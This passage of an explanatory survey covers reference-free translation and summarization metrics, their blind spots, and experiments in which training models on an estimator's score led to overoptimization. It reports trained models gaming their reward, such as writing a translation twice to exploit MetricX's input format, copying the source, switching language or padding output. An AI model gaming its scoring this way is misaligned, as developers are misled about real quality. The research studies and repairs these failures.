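| COMETKiwi-XXL | no | −0.537 | 0.414 | 0.653 |
| XCOMET-QE-Ensemble | no | −0.519 | 0.181 | 0.644 |
| MetricX-23-QE | no | −0.702 | 0.379 | 0.654 |

The metrics that were best at finding mistranslations tended to do worst on the wrong language. Of the 33 metrics, a variant of MetricX-23-QE had both the highest τ for mistranslation (0.721) and the lowest for the wrong language (−0.712). An estimator that compares meaning well will score the human Catalan translation above the machine's Spanish one because the Catalan is more accurate, and it has no information about which language was wanted. chrF, which only counts letter sequences shared with the reference, ranked 85% of the wrong-language examples correctly.

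An estimator can learn to reject a copy of the source without knowing the target language, because a translation should almost never be in the same language as its source. Amrhein and colleagues still expected copies to score well on metrics that compare embeddings, since a copy has the same embedding as its source. Some reference-free metrics did almost always score the copy above the real translation, but COMETKiwi usually rejected whole copies.

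This exception may be fragile. COMETKiwi's τ for all untranslated examples was 0.230 in 2022 but −0.105 in 2023, although the metric was the same. Moghe and colleagues found that about 7% of the ACES examples received different scores in the two years, even from unchanged metrics. They suspect the organizers processed the texts differently each year, particularly the double quotation marks.

A large language model that scores translations could do better, because its prompt can name the target language, but early results were poor. Without a reference, the GEMBA-DA prompt had a τ of −0.688 on translations into the wrong language and −0.606 on untranslated text. But it used only seven different scores for the whole collection, so many of its failures must have been ties, and these numbers don't show that it favored the wrong language. Newer models use the scale better and may well pass most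 of these examples. WMT's *Task description* for 2026 still lists ACES as an example for researchers building new tests of metrics.

Zouhar and colleagues recommend running a language identification program on the outputs and setting the score to 0 if the language is unexpected. This requires no reference, only a record of the requested language. It should also catch outputs that copy the entire source text, but it can't catch a bad translation in the right language.

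### A metric is also a translation program

Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022), in *On the Limitations of Reference-Free Evaluations of Generated Text*, argue that every reference-free metric is itself a generator. A typical translation program gives each possible translation y of a source x a score θ(x, y), then searches for the translation with the highest score:

translation = argmax over y of θ(x, y)

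A reference-free metric M(x, y) takes the same two inputs. A program can therefore use it in the same way:

metric's favorite = argmax over y of M(x, y)

A translation program can search for the output that a reference-free metric scores highest. Finding it exactly would mean scoring every possible text, but an approximate search is often good enough. The program can't do this with a reference-based metric, because it has no reference when it translates.

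Deutsch and colleagues searched for the favorites of three metrics and compared the results with the outputs of existing systems.

**Prism-src** scores other models' translations by the average log-probability that its own multilingual translation model assigns to the words, given the source. To find a high-scoring output, the researchers had this model translate the source with beam search, which builds a sentence word by word and keeps the most probable partial versions at each step.

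One of the paper's examples is the German sentence "Doch er ist nicht krank, er hat nur einen mächtigen Kater." "Kater" can mean either a tomcat or a hangover. The human reference is "But he is not ill, he only has quite a hangover," but the search returned "But he is not sick, he has only one powerful cat."

| Source expression | Human reference | Prism-src for the reference | Output of the search | Prism-src for the output |
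|---|---|---|---|---|
| "einen mächtigen Kater" | "quite a hangover" | −1.6 | "one powerful cat" | −0.4 |
| "mit Mann und Maus" (with everything one has) | "everything they had" | −4.8 | "with man and mouse" | −0.4 |

If the scores are natural logarithms, −0.4 corresponds to a typical probability of 67% for each word, −1.6 to 20% and −4.8 to less than 1%. The model evidently assigns a much higher probability to a word-for-word translation than to an idiomatic one. When it serves as the metric, a system that translates the idiom correctly therefore scores lower than one that makes the model's own mistake. This weakness isn't obvious from the formula, because a literal translation is in the right language, is fairly fluent and has a counterpart for every source word.

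The search's outputs had the highest Prism-src scores of any system across the language pairs from WMT 2019, but their scores were about average on BLEURT, which uses references.

COMET-QE is a regressor trained on human ratings, so it can't write a translation directly. The researchers instead used it to rerank the output of a strong translation system that Facebook had entered in the 2019 competition. The system produced several candidates for each sentence, and the researchers kept the one with the highest COMET-QE score. For German into English, the selected translations averaged 0.478, which is 38% higher than the best competition entry's 0.347, without any new training.

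QuestEval scores a summary by generating questions and answers from both the source document and the summary, then checking how many of the questions a question-answering model answers correctly from the other text. It can also give more weight to questions that a human summary would probably answer. Researchers built summaries by copying sentences from the document, each time adding the one that raised the QuestEval score most, until the summary reached the required length. These summaries got the highest QuestEval scores on both collections they tested. But on one of them, REALSumm, they were among the worst by ROUGE-2, which counts word pairs shared with a human summary.

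No person judged these outputs. Deutsch and colleagues explain that a fair comparison would also have required new ratings for all the other systems, which was too expensive. Their only evidence of overall quality is BLEURT and ROUGE scores. Both metrics can underrate a good text that differs from the reference, so the scores don't establish how bad the outputs were. The output about the powerful cat is clearly wrong, but it was picked as an example and may not be typical.

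The general argument is weaker than it may seem, because the existence of a best output is harmless in itself. A bilingual person who rates translations without a reference also gives each source and translation a score, and a program could in principle search for the translation that person would score highest. If the person is a good judge, that translation would be excellent. The trouble comes from a particular metric's errors, because a search will find the outputs that the metric overrates.

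How bad these outputs are depends partly on which texts the program can choose from. With COMET-QE, every candidate came from a strong translation system, so even the most overrated one was probably a reasonable translation. The programs that exploited grammar metrics could return any of millions of sentences, and they found much worse texts.

### Human translations that scored below machine output

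Deutsch and colleagues also scored the human references as if they were the output of another system. For German into English, the references scored higher on Prism-src than only one of the competing systems. On QuestEval, nearly all the summarization systems scored higher than the human summaries. The bias was weaker for COMET-QE, but its reranked outputs still scored well above the references.

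They attribute this bias to training data. Prism-src's model was trained on ordinary translation data, as the competing systems were, and the part of QuestEval that weights questions was trained on the same news summaries as the summarization systems. Models with similar training tend to make similar choices and mistakes. COMET-QE was probably less biased because it was trained on human ratings instead, including ratings of human translations.

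The researchers assume that the human texts were better than the machine output. This was reasonable for many of these systems, but it is less safe now that machine translations can outrank the references, as in the annotations that Kim and colleagues examined, so a low score for a human translation is no longer proof of a faulty metric. The idioms are stronger evidence, because anyone who knows German can see which translation is right.

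To measure the bias more directly, Deutsch and colleagues took the outputs each metric scored highest and used them in place of human references to compute every translation system's BERTScore. These BERTScores correlated with the systems' Prism-src scores at 0.95 on average, and with their COMET-QE scores at 0.92. For summaries, they compared QuestEval with another question-based metric and found a correlation of 0.88. Scoring a system without a reference was nearly the same as measuring how closely its output resembled the metric's highest-scoring one. A system that translated better than the metric's own model would lose points wherever its output differed from that model's.

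These correlations don't show that the rankings were wrong. If the outputs a metric favors are good translations, resembling them is a sign of quality. Agrawal and colleagues (2021) found no evidence that Prism-src ranked a system too high because its translations resembled Prism-src's own. Deutsch and colleagues acknowledge this result but maintain that the bias exists.

"On the Limitations of Reference-Free Evaluations of Generated Text" recommends using reference-free metrics for diagnosis and not to measure progress. For example, perplexity can show that a system's summaries have become less fluent, but if researchers compete on perplexity, the language model used to compute it will win. The paper recommends spending money on collecting references instead. This is safe advice for a research competition, but it doesn't help a translation service that has to choose among candidate translations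 of a new sentence, which has no reference.

### Choosing and evaluating with the same metric

A developer who reranks translations with a metric should not use the same metric to measure the improvement. Suppose each candidate's score is its true quality plus a random error, and that the two are independent and each have a standard deviation of 1 point. The highest-scoring of ten candidates then scores 2.18 points above average, but its true quality is only 1.09 points above average, because reranking selects for errors that raise the score as much as for quality.

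Measured with this metric, the improvement is the full 2.18 points. Measured with a second metric whose errors are unrelated, it would be about 1.09. If the second metric shares some of the first one's errors, the result will fall in between. Two metrics from the COMET family may share many errors, since they were trained on much the same ratings.

In the reranking experiment, the COMET-QE score rose from 0.347 to 0.478, the largest effect that Deutsch and colleagues report in figures. Because COMET-QE also chose the outputs, the rise can't show how much the translations improved.

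Metrics that use references can have the same problem. In minimum Bayes risk decoding, a program generates many candidate translations, scores each one using the others as references, and keeps the one with the highest average score. This lets a developer optimize COMET without a human reference. Zouhar and colleagues report that Unbabel-Tower70B, a system in the 2024 WMT competition, used this method and dominated all the automatic metrics, but was less dominant when people judged the translations. The automatic scores exaggerated its lead, though it may still have been a very good system, and reranking and minimum Bayes risk decoding can still produce better translations.

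Zouhar and colleagues ask developers to disclose when they use such methods and to build their systems on several metrics that are less correlated with each other. (Training a model on a metric's score is a more powerful form of the same search.)

### The case for relying on the source

Gain and colleagues reach almost the opposite conclusion to Deutsch and colleagues. They argue that a translation's adequacy can only be judged against the source, because a reference is just one person's reading of it. They want researchers to use reference-free estimation as the main way to evaluate adequacy, rather than as a substitute when references are missing.

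They support this with their experiment on COMET, in which they replaced the source or the reference with an unrelated one. The full experiment covered 6,902 good translations from ACES, in 14 directions, and two newer metrics that, like COMET, take both a source and a reference. The last column of the table divides the damage from the wrong reference by the damage from the wrong source.

| Metric | Right texts | Wrong source | Wrong reference | Ratio |
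|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMET | 0.882 | 0.840 | 0.446 | 10.4 |
| XCOMET-XXL | 0.846 | 0.438 | 0.236 | 1.5 |
| MetricX-24-Hybrid-XL (lower is better) | 3.2 | 12.5 | 15.6 | 1.3 |

COMET depended more on the reference than on the source for 99.5% of the translations. The newer metrics weigh the two much more evenly. For MetricX, the ratio of the reference's influence to the source's was 1.68 for translations into English. It was 0.99 for translations out of English, so there the source mattered as much as the reference. This may be because MetricX relies on whichever text is in English, but the experiment included no language pairs without English to test this.

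The experiment shows which text the metrics rely on, but not that relying on the reference is a mistake. In normal use, the reference is a translation of the source, and comparing two English sentences is easier than comparing a German sentence with an English one. Depending on a good reference may therefore be the most reliable way to score a translation accurately, but it causes errors when the reference is unclear or misleading.

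In one ACES example set, the German source says that the manager fired "die Bäckerin", a female baker, while the English reference says only "the baker". The metric has to rank "the female baker" against "the male baker", and only the source shows which is correct. On this and similar sets, the reference-free COMETKiwi had an average τ of 0.673, while the best reference-based metric, COMET-22, had 0.333. BERTScore, which doesn't use the source, had −0.001, the same as guessing.

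In another set, the incorrect translation copies most of the reference's wording but changes the meaning, for example by swapping Oslo and Zurich in a list of dates and places. The good translation uses different words. Both kinds of metric did poorly, but those that used a reference did worse, averaging 0.05 compared with 0.23 for reference-free metrics.

References can also mislead a metric about over-literal translations. One machine translation into German turned "dragon flies" into "Drachenfliegen", a literal compound of "dragon" and "flies". Amrhein and colleagues corrected errors like this with either the word in the reference ("Libellen") or a synonym ("Wasserjungfern"). With the synonym, the average τ was 0.32 lower than with the reference word for reference-based metrics, and 0.12 higher for reference-free metrics.

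These results support Gain and colleagues' argument, but ACES is not a neutral test of it. Moghe and colleagues note that reference-free metrics do well on ACES partly because its examples make the reference useless or misleading. Real test sets contain fewer such examples.

References have often helped on real test sets. In the 2025 results of Lavie and colleagues, for example, simple reference-based metrics beat language models at the segment level. Gain and colleagues describe an experiment by Huang and colleagues (2024) in which GPT-3.5 judged translations with a system-level accuracy of 0.891 when given a reference but no source, and 0.876 when given both. Gain and colleagues argue that this shows a weakness of the model, which compares English with English better than it compares two languages, and that removing the source would hide the weakness without repairing it.

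The 2026 WMT results partly support that reply, because the strongest language models did best without a reference. A reference adds less as models get better at comparing languages.

Gain and colleagues suggest that a language model judge could first rate the translation against the source alone, then see the reference. They have not tested this, and they warn that a metric can be highly sensitive to the source without understanding it.

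## Translation: training a model on an estimator's score

Reranking picks the highest-scoring translation from those a system already produces. Training on the score changes the system so that it produces more translations like the ones that scored well. If the estimator overrates a rare kind of wrong translation, training can make that kind common. The score then keeps rising while the translations get worse, which researchers call overoptimization.

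Developers take this risk because the method needs only source sentences. Good human translations are scarce for most language pairs, while text in a single language is much easier to find.

### How a rare error spreads

He, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Machine Translation with Human Feedback*, gave the first full account of overoptimization with translation estimators. Their training method, RAFT (reward-ranked fine-tuning), repeats four steps:

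1. Draw 1,024 source sentences.
2. Have the model write eight translations of each, with some randomness so that they differ.
3. Score the translations with the estimator and keep the best one for each sentence.
4. Train the model on these translations as if they were correct.

Suppose a model makes a certain error in 0.1% of its translations, and the estimator always scores a translation with that error above a correct one. If the model generates eight candidates for each sentence and trains on the one with the highest score, 1 − 0.999⁸, or 0.8%, of the training examples contain the error. If each round leaves the model making the error as often as it appears in the training examples, the rate rises to 6% after the second round, 40% after the third and 98% after the fourth.

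Real training is slower, because one batch changes a model only a little and no estimator overrates an error every time. But He and colleagues saw a similar curve, in which overlong and wrong-language outputs stayed rare through the early and middle stages of training and then surged. A developer who checked only the early outputs would have found little wrong.

Most later researchers use GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which learns from all the candidates instead of only the best. For each candidate, it computes

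advantage = (score − average score of the candidates) / standard deviation of their scores

Training makes candidates with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. If seven candidates score 0.80 and an overrated one scores 0.90, the overrated one has an advantage of 2.65 and the others each have −0.38. These advantages would be the same if the overrated candidate scored only 0.81, because the formula divides by the standard deviation of the scores. Even slight overrating can therefore have a large effect when the other candidates are about equally good. Developers usually add a penalty for moving far from the original model, which slows the spread of an error but doesn't lower the score the estimator gives it.

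### Overlong and German translations from Chinese

He et al. tested 12 settings, combining three estimators, two models and two groups of languages. The models were LLaMA-2-7B, a general language model, and NLLB-200-1.3B, built to translate between 200 languages. The high-resource group paired English with Chinese and German, and the low-resource group paired Ukrainian with English and Czech. They trained each model first on existing translations, then on an estimator's score.

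One example is a Chinese heading that the model had to translate into English. The scores come from a version of COMET-QE:

| Output | Error | Score |
|---|---|---|
| "The rule of drinking Red Label Whisky:" | none | 2.84 |
| The same heading, followed by five pieces of advice such as "Never drink alone" | far too long | 5.60 |
| "So trinkt man Red-Label-Whisky:" | German instead of English | 4.58 |

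The advice nearly doubled the score. It is fluent and on topic, but none of it is in the source. The German heading also scored well because the estimator has no input for the requested language.

The worst collapse with this estimator was in NLLB's low-resource languages. The table shows scores on two reference-based metrics, where 100 is roughly perfect, before training on the estimator, after training on it, and after training with a penalty that He and colleagues added to fix the collapse.

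| Direction | COMET-22: before | Estimator alone | With penalty | BLEURT: before | Estimator alone | With penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to Ukrainian | 83.1 | 85.2 | 84.5 | 70.2 | 72.5 | 71.3 |
| Ukrainian to English | 71.1 | 64.7 | 77.7 | 62.7 | 33.2 | 67.0 |
| Ukrainian to Czech | 73.2 | 70.5 | 83.1 | 61.5 | 29.7 | 70.3 |
| Czech to Ukrainian | 57.3 | 73.8 | 72.0 | 43.4 | 30.1 | 55.1 |
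| Average | 71.2 | 73.6 | 79.3 | 59.4 | 41.4 | 65.9 |

Average BLEURT fell by 18 points while average COMET-22 rose by 2.4. When the researchers read the outputs, they found severe wrong-language errors. A developer who looked only at average COMET-22 would have concluded that training had worked.

Czech into Ukrainian accounts for most of the rise in COMET-22. The collapsed model scored higher there than the repaired one (73.8 against 72.0), although its output had far less character overlap with the reference (a chrF of 10.3 against 43.3). He et al. suggest that COMET-22 and COMET-QE are similar enough to overrate the same errors, so COMET-22 was a poor independent check even though it uses a reference.

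The collapse also occurred when UniTE-MUP, an estimator from another research group, replaced COMET-QE, and BLEURT on the same languages fell from 59.4 to 39.4. But LLaMA-2 improved on the low-resource languages without any penalty, from 58.6 to 69.6. The researchers suspect that the severity depends on the languages, the estimator and the starting model, but they don't offer a way to predict it.

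### The penalty for length and language

The repair subtracts a penalty P from the score of any translation that has a suspicious length or is in the wrong language:

adjusted score = score − P if either check fails, and the plain score otherwise

RAFT trains only on the best candidate, so He and colleagues set P to infinity, which excludes a failing candidate whenever another one passes. They used a language identification program to check the language. To check the length, they divided the length of the translation by the length of the source and accepted only the most common half of the ratios found in the original training data. This check is strict enough to fail about half of those training translations, but RAFT needs only one acceptable candidate out of eight.

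The penalty raised NLLB's average BLEURT on the low-resource languages to 65.9, from a starting score of 59.4. With UniTE-MUP and the penalty, the model reached 65.8. But on the high-resource languages, NLLB's BLEURT fell slightly with UniTE-MUP, from 61.2 to 61.0 without the penalty and 60.5 with it. The researchers suspect that the model had learned errors that neither check covers. A fluent sentence of normal length in the right language can still contain invented facts. They also warn that language identification is unreliable for languages with very little text.

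Professional translators compared LLaMA-2's translations between English and Chinese before and after training with the penalty. They judged the later translation at least as good in 92.5% of cases into Chinese and 87.3% into English. These figures include ties, so they don't show how often the translations improved. They are also weak evidence of how well the penalty repairs a collapse, because training on the estimator alone had raised BLEURT in this setting.

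Developers keep using this kind of training because of its results in low-resource translation. Training LLaMA-2 with an estimator's scores on about 10,000 source sentences improved it more than continued training on up to 3 million extra sentence pairs collected from Wikipedia, probably because many of those pairs were poor translations.

### One hotel review for a thousand sentences

BLEURT exposed the collapse in He's experiment, but it can also fail when it becomes the training target. In Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023), *BLEURT Has Universal Translations*, the researchers trained translation models on six metrics, one at a time. Their method, minimum risk training, takes 12 likely translations of each source and lowers

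risk = sum over candidates of (probability of the candidate × its loss)

where the loss is high when the metric's score is low. The model can lower this risk by moving probability to the candidates that score best.

A model trained on BLEURT scores to translate English into German often ignored its input. It translated 689 of 3,003 test sentences into the same clumsy German hotel review, about a good location and helpful staff, and another 386 into a version that differed only in one capital letter. Together, these two outputs made up more than a third of the translations.

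BLEURT compares an output with a reference, so it should easily reject a hotel review that has nothing to do with it. It didn't:

| Reference | BLEURT score of the hotel review |
|---|---|
| "123" | 0.869 |
| "a" | 0.897 |
| "May the sunshine always be with you." | 0.834 |

During training, the average BLEURT score rose by 15% while BLEU fell by 100%, so hardly any word sequences still matched the references. Like "The weather is mild." in grammar correction, the review is a fixed output that scores well, but here training found it without anyone looking for it.

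Yan and colleagues found many hotel reviews in the text used to train the translation model, which made reviews easy for it to produce. They suspect BLEURT overrates reviews because its training data comes partly from the same kind of text, but they didn't test this by retraining BLEURT without the reviews. Another metric, BARTScore, gave high scores to long repetitions of "Mallorca!" when they used it to train a German-to-English model. BARTScore uses the probability a model assigns to a text, and repetitive text is often easy to predict.

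When Yan and colleagues trained on COMET and UniTE for English into German, BLEU fell by 15–39%, but neither metric caused such a collapse. Their version of UniTE, UniTE-MUP, later ruined NLLB's low-resource translations when He and colleagues gave it only the source. Yan and colleagues had given it a reference, which may have prevented a collapse, but the experiments also used different models, languages and training methods.

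Two repairs worked for BLEURT. One mixed the BLEURT-based training with ordinary training on human translations, giving the ordinary part 40% to 60% of the weight. The other combined BLEURT with a second metric, either BERTScore or COMET. To check for repeated outputs, the researchers measured the entropy of the translations, which for 3,003 sentences reaches a maximum of 11.55 bits when all of them are different. Training on BLEURT alone reduced it to 6.58 bits, the entropy of about 96 equally common sentences. With either combination of metrics, it was 11.55 bits.

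A second metric helps only if it doesn't overrate the same outputs. Yan and colleagues found that scores from metrics built on the same pre-trained network tend to rise and fall together during training, so combining two such metrics may give less protection. They also point out that comparing metrics can't reveal a weakness that all of them share.

### An estimator that was right 99.5% of the time

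An estimator can be very accurate in tests and still fail during training. In *RIVAL*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) tried to improve a small language model's translations of informal video subtitles. They trained an estimator to distinguish the small model's translations from better ones by GPT-4o, and it was right 99.5% of the time. When they trained the small model on the estimator's score, the score rose steadily, but the model learned to add content that wasn't in the subtitles. Its translations were worse than those it produced after ordinary training on GPT-4o's translations of the same texts.

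The test had covered only outputs from GPT-4o and the original small model. During training, the small model began to produce translations unlike any the estimator had been trained on. Li and colleagues therefore retrained the estimator after each round, using the model's latest outputs as examples of weak translations. If an invented sentence scored well in one round, the estimator was then trained to score it lower. Retraining alone was unstable, so they also trained the estimator to predict BLEU. The method still needs better translations for comparison, which a developer may not have for a rare language.

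### Training on MetricX: 92% in the wrong language

Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) studied overoptimization on a much larger scale in *Mending the Holes*, with over a thousand translation directions. Their estimator, MetricX-24 used without references, scores translations from −25 (worst) to 0 (perfect).

They give several bad translations of an English sentence about USA Gymnastics, which the model should have translated into Chinese:

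| Output | MetricX |
|---|---|
| Chinese, with an invented remark about athletes not having to worry about safety | −2.05 |
| Korean instead of Chinese | −2.36 |
| The same Chinese translation written twice | −2.91 |
| An English paraphrase of the source | −3.08 |

All four scored within about three points of perfect. The English paraphrase nearly copies the source, and a complete copy scores even higher. Liu and colleagues report that some models learned to repeat their input and that the estimator gave these copies a perfect score.

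Writing the translation twice exploits MetricX's input format. The metric can work with or without a reference, and any reference comes after the translation in the same text. The second copy therefore appears where a reference would be, and the first copy matches it perfectly. A small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, learned to write the translation twice for every sentence. The larger models in the study didn't, and the researchers don't explain why.

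Their main experiment used LLaMAX3-8B-Alpaca, a language model specialized in translation. Its output was in the wrong language in 7.67% of cases before training and in 92.43% after training on MetricX alone. For translations from the seven main test languages, spBLEU (BLEU calculated on pieces of words) fell from 15.7 to 1.5.

### Three repairs, one after another

Liu and colleagues call their repaired training method WALAR. It first gives a translation −25, the lowest score on MetricX's scale, if a program called GlotLID detects the wrong language. This reduced the share of wrong-language outputs to 3.96%, but the model still tended to add content.

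The second repair is a word-alignment score. A multilingual embedding model looks for pairs of source and output words with similar meanings in context. Precision is the number of pairs divided by the number of words in the output, and recall is the number of pairs divided by the number of words in the source. The alignment score combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

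Invented content lowers precision, and omissions lower recall. Suppose a ten-word translation matches eight words of a ten-word source. Precision, recall and F1 are all 0.8. If the model adds ten invented words, precision drops to 0.4 and F1 to 0.53. WALAR multiplies F1 by 20, so the extra words lower the score by 5.3 points. The padded Chinese translation in the table was only 2.05 points short of a perfect MetricX score, so padding could not have raised its MetricX score enough to offset that loss.

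Unfortunately, the alignment score also rewards copied source words, since a copied word matches its source almost perfectly. A model can exploit this by leaving some English words in a Chinese sentence. GlotLID often misses such mixtures, probably because it assigns one language to the whole text. The third repair is therefore a detector for mixed-language text, MaskLID. It hides passages in other languages before the program calculates the alignment, so that copied words earn nothing. The complete reward is

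reward = −25 if the language is wrong, and otherwise MetricX + 20 × F1 of the source and the masked output

The researchers tested how much the parts contribute. Each pair of numbers in the next table gives the result for translations from the seven main test languages, then for translations into them. xCOMET uses references here, and outputs in the wrong language get its lowest score. The references averaged 62 tokens (words or pieces of words).

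| Training | Wrong language | Average length | spBLEU | xCOMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.67% | 83 tokens | 15.7 / 18.8 | 65.7 / 69.5 |
| MetricX alone | 92.43% | 40 tokens | 1.5 / 3.3 | 0.0 / 0.1 |
| MetricX and language check | 3.96% | 79 tokens | 12.4 / 13.7 | **70.8 / 73.0** |
| Full WALAR | 4.44% | 65 tokens | **18.1 / 20.9** | 70.3 / 72.4 |

In Liu and colleagues' results, the language check alone scored slightly higher on xCOMET than the full method, although they write that the full method did best on both metrics. On spBLEU, the full method was far ahead, and the model with only the language check did worse than the untrained one. The researchers attribute this to added content. Length can't be the whole explanation, since the untrained model's outputs were even longer and still scored higher.

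They trust spBLEU more, because it only counts matching pieces of text, whereas a neural metric like xCOMET may share MetricX's weaknesses. This seems reasonable given what happened with COMET-22, though spBLEU shares BLEU's bias against valid rewordings.

The choice of alignment weight also depended on the metric. On separate data, increasing the weight from 0 to 5 raised spBLEU from 12.9 to 18.3 and xCOMET from 73.6 to 74.0. Increasing it to 20 raised spBLEU to 19.7 but lowered xCOMET to 72.5, and at 25 both were clearly lower. Liu and colleagues chose 20, but a weight of 5 would have achieved about four-fifths of the spBLEU gain without lowering xCOMET.

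A high weight on alignment might also encourage over-literal translations like "with man and mouse", which align better with the source than idiomatic ones do. The researchers didn't test idioms separately.

People did prefer the trained model overall. Native speakers compared its translations with the original LLaMAX model's in two directions:

| Direction | WALAR better | Equal | Original better |
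|---|---|---|---|
| Azerbaijani to Portuguese | 42% | 34% | 24% |
| English to Kannada | 51% | 39% | 10% |

With WALAR, the average rating from Gemini 3 Flash, which judged translations in about 1,400 directions using references, rose from 57 to 67 out of 100. This is good evidence that WALAR improves translation. But the human evaluation didn't include the model trained with only the language check, so it can't settle the disagreement between spBLEU and xCOMET. Liu and colleagues also used GlotLID both in the reward and to measure the share of wrong-language outputs, so the measurement would probably miss any text that GlotLID misidentified during training.

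### Later training runs with fewer repairs

Some models don't need all three repairs. In *Reference-Free Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning for MT*, Garcia-Estrada, Escolano and Fonallosa (2026) trained NLLB models without a language check. Their reward was the average of COMETKiwi and LaBSE, which measures the similarity between embeddings of the source and the translation. The models improved in all 13 languages tested, by up to 5.0 points on chrF++, a version of chrF that also counts words.

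One of these models was the 1.3-billion-parameter NLLB that had collapsed in He's experiment. Garcia-Estrada and colleagues trained only a small set of added weights and penalized the model for moving away from its original behavior, which may have prevented a collapse. They suspect some overoptimization in Yoruba, where the larger model gained only 0.1 points on chrF++ and lost a little on COMET-22. COMETKiwi was also worse than LaBSE at ranking Yoruba translations of known quality, so half of the reward was less reliable for that language.

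Han, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Free Post-Training of Open Large Language Models for Multilingual Machine Translation*, cite the WALAR paper and keep its language check but not its alignment score. A translation in the wrong language gets a reward of 0. Any other translation gets the average of its COMETKiwi and XCOMET scores, both computed without references.

To limit the drift caused by training, they average the model's weights from before and after:

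final weights = 0.5 × weights before + 0.5 × weights after

Across models of three sizes, this recovered 2.8 to 4.2 points of spBLEU and lowered reference-based XCOMET by only about half a point. The final models still scored 1.2 points lower on spBLEU than before training, so training alone must have lowered it by nearly 5 points on average. Their reference-based XCOMET score was 1.2 points higher than before training.

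Han and colleagues regard the loss in spBLEU as less informative than the gains on neural metrics, because spBLEU compares each translation with a single reference. Liu and colleagues take nearly the opposite view, and the disagreement can't be settled from the metrics alone. Han's largest model also beat Google Translate, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 on reference-free XCOMET and COMETKiwi, but it was trained to raise those two scores, so the result is weak evidence about which system translates best. Google Translate and Gemini 3 Pro had higher spBLEU than Han's model.

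### No reward for an unchanged draft

Copying becomes attractive again when a model learns to edit its own translations. In *PEGRL* (Shen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a model writes eight drafts of each translation and then eight edited versions of each draft. An edited version's reward is its COMETKiwi score plus its chrF++ or BLEU score, so the reward isn't purely reference-free. A draft's reward is the average of its edited versions' rewards.

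Returning the draft unchanged is a safe choice under this reward, because an edit can introduce new errors. Shen and colleagues therefore give an unchanged draft a reward of 0 unless its estimated quality is at least 0.95. They also give excessively long or repetitive outputs a reward of −1.

One of their examples shows both the benefit and the cost of the rule. The English source is about a woman's "real fear of food waste", and the model translates it into Finnish. The rewards below follow from the published scores, assuming that the threshold applies to COMETKiwi:

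| Draft | Edit | COMETKiwi | COMETKiwi + chrF++ | Reward under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contains a misspelled word for "loss" | Replaces it with a correct word for "disappearing" | 0.859 | 1.223 | 1.223 |
| "A genuine concern about the loss of food" | None | 0.885 | 1.283 | 0 |
| "A genuine concern about the loss of food" | Replaces "loss" with a misspelled word for "use" | 0.477 | 0.881 | 0.881 |

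The rule should encourage the first edit. But the second draft was already acceptable, and the rule rewards a harmful edit to it more than leaving it alone. A lower threshold would protect more good drafts, but it would also let the model leave more mediocre ones unchanged.

The complete method still worked better than training on translation alone. From English into Finnish, an 8-billion-parameter model scored 76.5 on xCOMET, compared with 69.8 for the same model trained only to translate and 58.2 before training. With GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro as judges, PEGRL's translations won more comparisons than they lost in all four directions, although Gemini's count from Chinese into English was only 459 to 453, with 86 ties or invalid answers. These comparisons test the whole method, so they don't isolate the effect of the rule about unchanged drafts.

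## Summarization: extracts that score as faithful summaries

A summary should give the main points of a document and add nothing that the document doesn't support. A faithfulness score, also called a factual consistency score, measures the second requirement by comparing the summary with the document, so it doesn't need a reference summary. A sentence copied from the document should pass any such check, even if it is the least important sentence in the document.

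### Entailment and question answering

Entailment is one of the two methods that most faithfulness scores use. A trained model estimates the probability that the document logically implies the summary, and that probability is the score. One such metric, FactCC, was trained on news sentences that its developers had altered by fixed rules to create errors. Another, DAE, checks whether the document supports each grammatical link between two words of the summary.

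A question-answering score such as *FEQA* (2020) compares the answers that the two texts give to the same questions, much as QuestEval does.

Suppose a short article reads: "The council closed Mill Bridge on Tuesday after engineers found cracks in two supports. Repairs will take until May. A spokesman spoke to reporters outside the town hall." A program returns only the last sentence as its summary. The article implies that sentence, and the question "Where did the spokesman speak?" has the same answer in both texts, so the summary should get full marks from either method even though it doesn't mention the bridge. "Cracks have shut a bridge until spring" is a much better summary but could score lower, because the scoring model has to infer that a closed bridge is shut and that May is in spring.

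Prompts for language-model judges often omit importance too. Under one prompt in *Averaging Bias* (2026), for example, the model should accept a sentence only if the document supports every factual claim in it. The model should also accept, with low confidence, even an empty connective such as "In summary,".

In practice, the advantage of copying can be small. *GenerationPrograms* (2025) compares extracts with newly written summaries of documents retrieved to answer questions. On MiniCheck, a trained faithfulness metric, the extracts averaged 94.9 and the written summaries 91.1, but the extracts shared less wording with the reference answers (28.1 against 32.3 on ROUGE-L). The extracts led on MiniCheck in only one of the two datasets, and the written summaries scored slightly higher in the other.

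### Coverage and density

Researchers measure copying with two formulas from Grusky and colleagues (2018). Both start by finding the fragments, or runs of words, that the summary shares with the document:

coverage = total length of the fragments / length of the summary

density = sum of the squared lengths of the fragments / length of the summary

All lengths are in words. The table applies the formulas to three summaries of the first sentence about the bridge.

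| Summary | Fragment lengths | Coverage | Density |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole sentence, copied | 14 | 100% | 14 |
| "Engineers found cracks in Mill Bridge." | 4 and 2 | 100% | 3.33 |
| "Damage shut a bridge." | 1 | 25% | 0.25 |

Coverage is the same for a copied sentence and a new one built out of the document's words, but density is higher for the copy because squaring fragment lengths gives long fragments more weight. Researchers call summaries with high values extractive and those with low values abstractive.

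### Density predicts ratings as well as trained metrics do

In *Spurious Correlations in Reference-Free Evaluation of Text Generation*, Durmus, Ladhak and Hashimoto (2022) tested whether trained metrics predict human ratings better than such simple measures. They used published ratings of how faithful 16 systems' summaries were to CNN and Daily Mail articles. Density agreed with the ratings about as well as DAE, and significantly better than FactCC.

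| Metric | Rank correlation with human ratings | Rank correlation with density |
|---|---|---|
| FactCC | 0.36 | 0.59 |
| DAE | 0.38 | 0.76 |

Both metrics correlated much more strongly with density than with human ratings. Some correlation with density is expected, since copied text is usually faithful. If DAE measured only density, its correlation with the ratings would be roughly 0.76 × 0.38, or 0.29. The actual correlation is higher, so DAE probably measures a little more than density.

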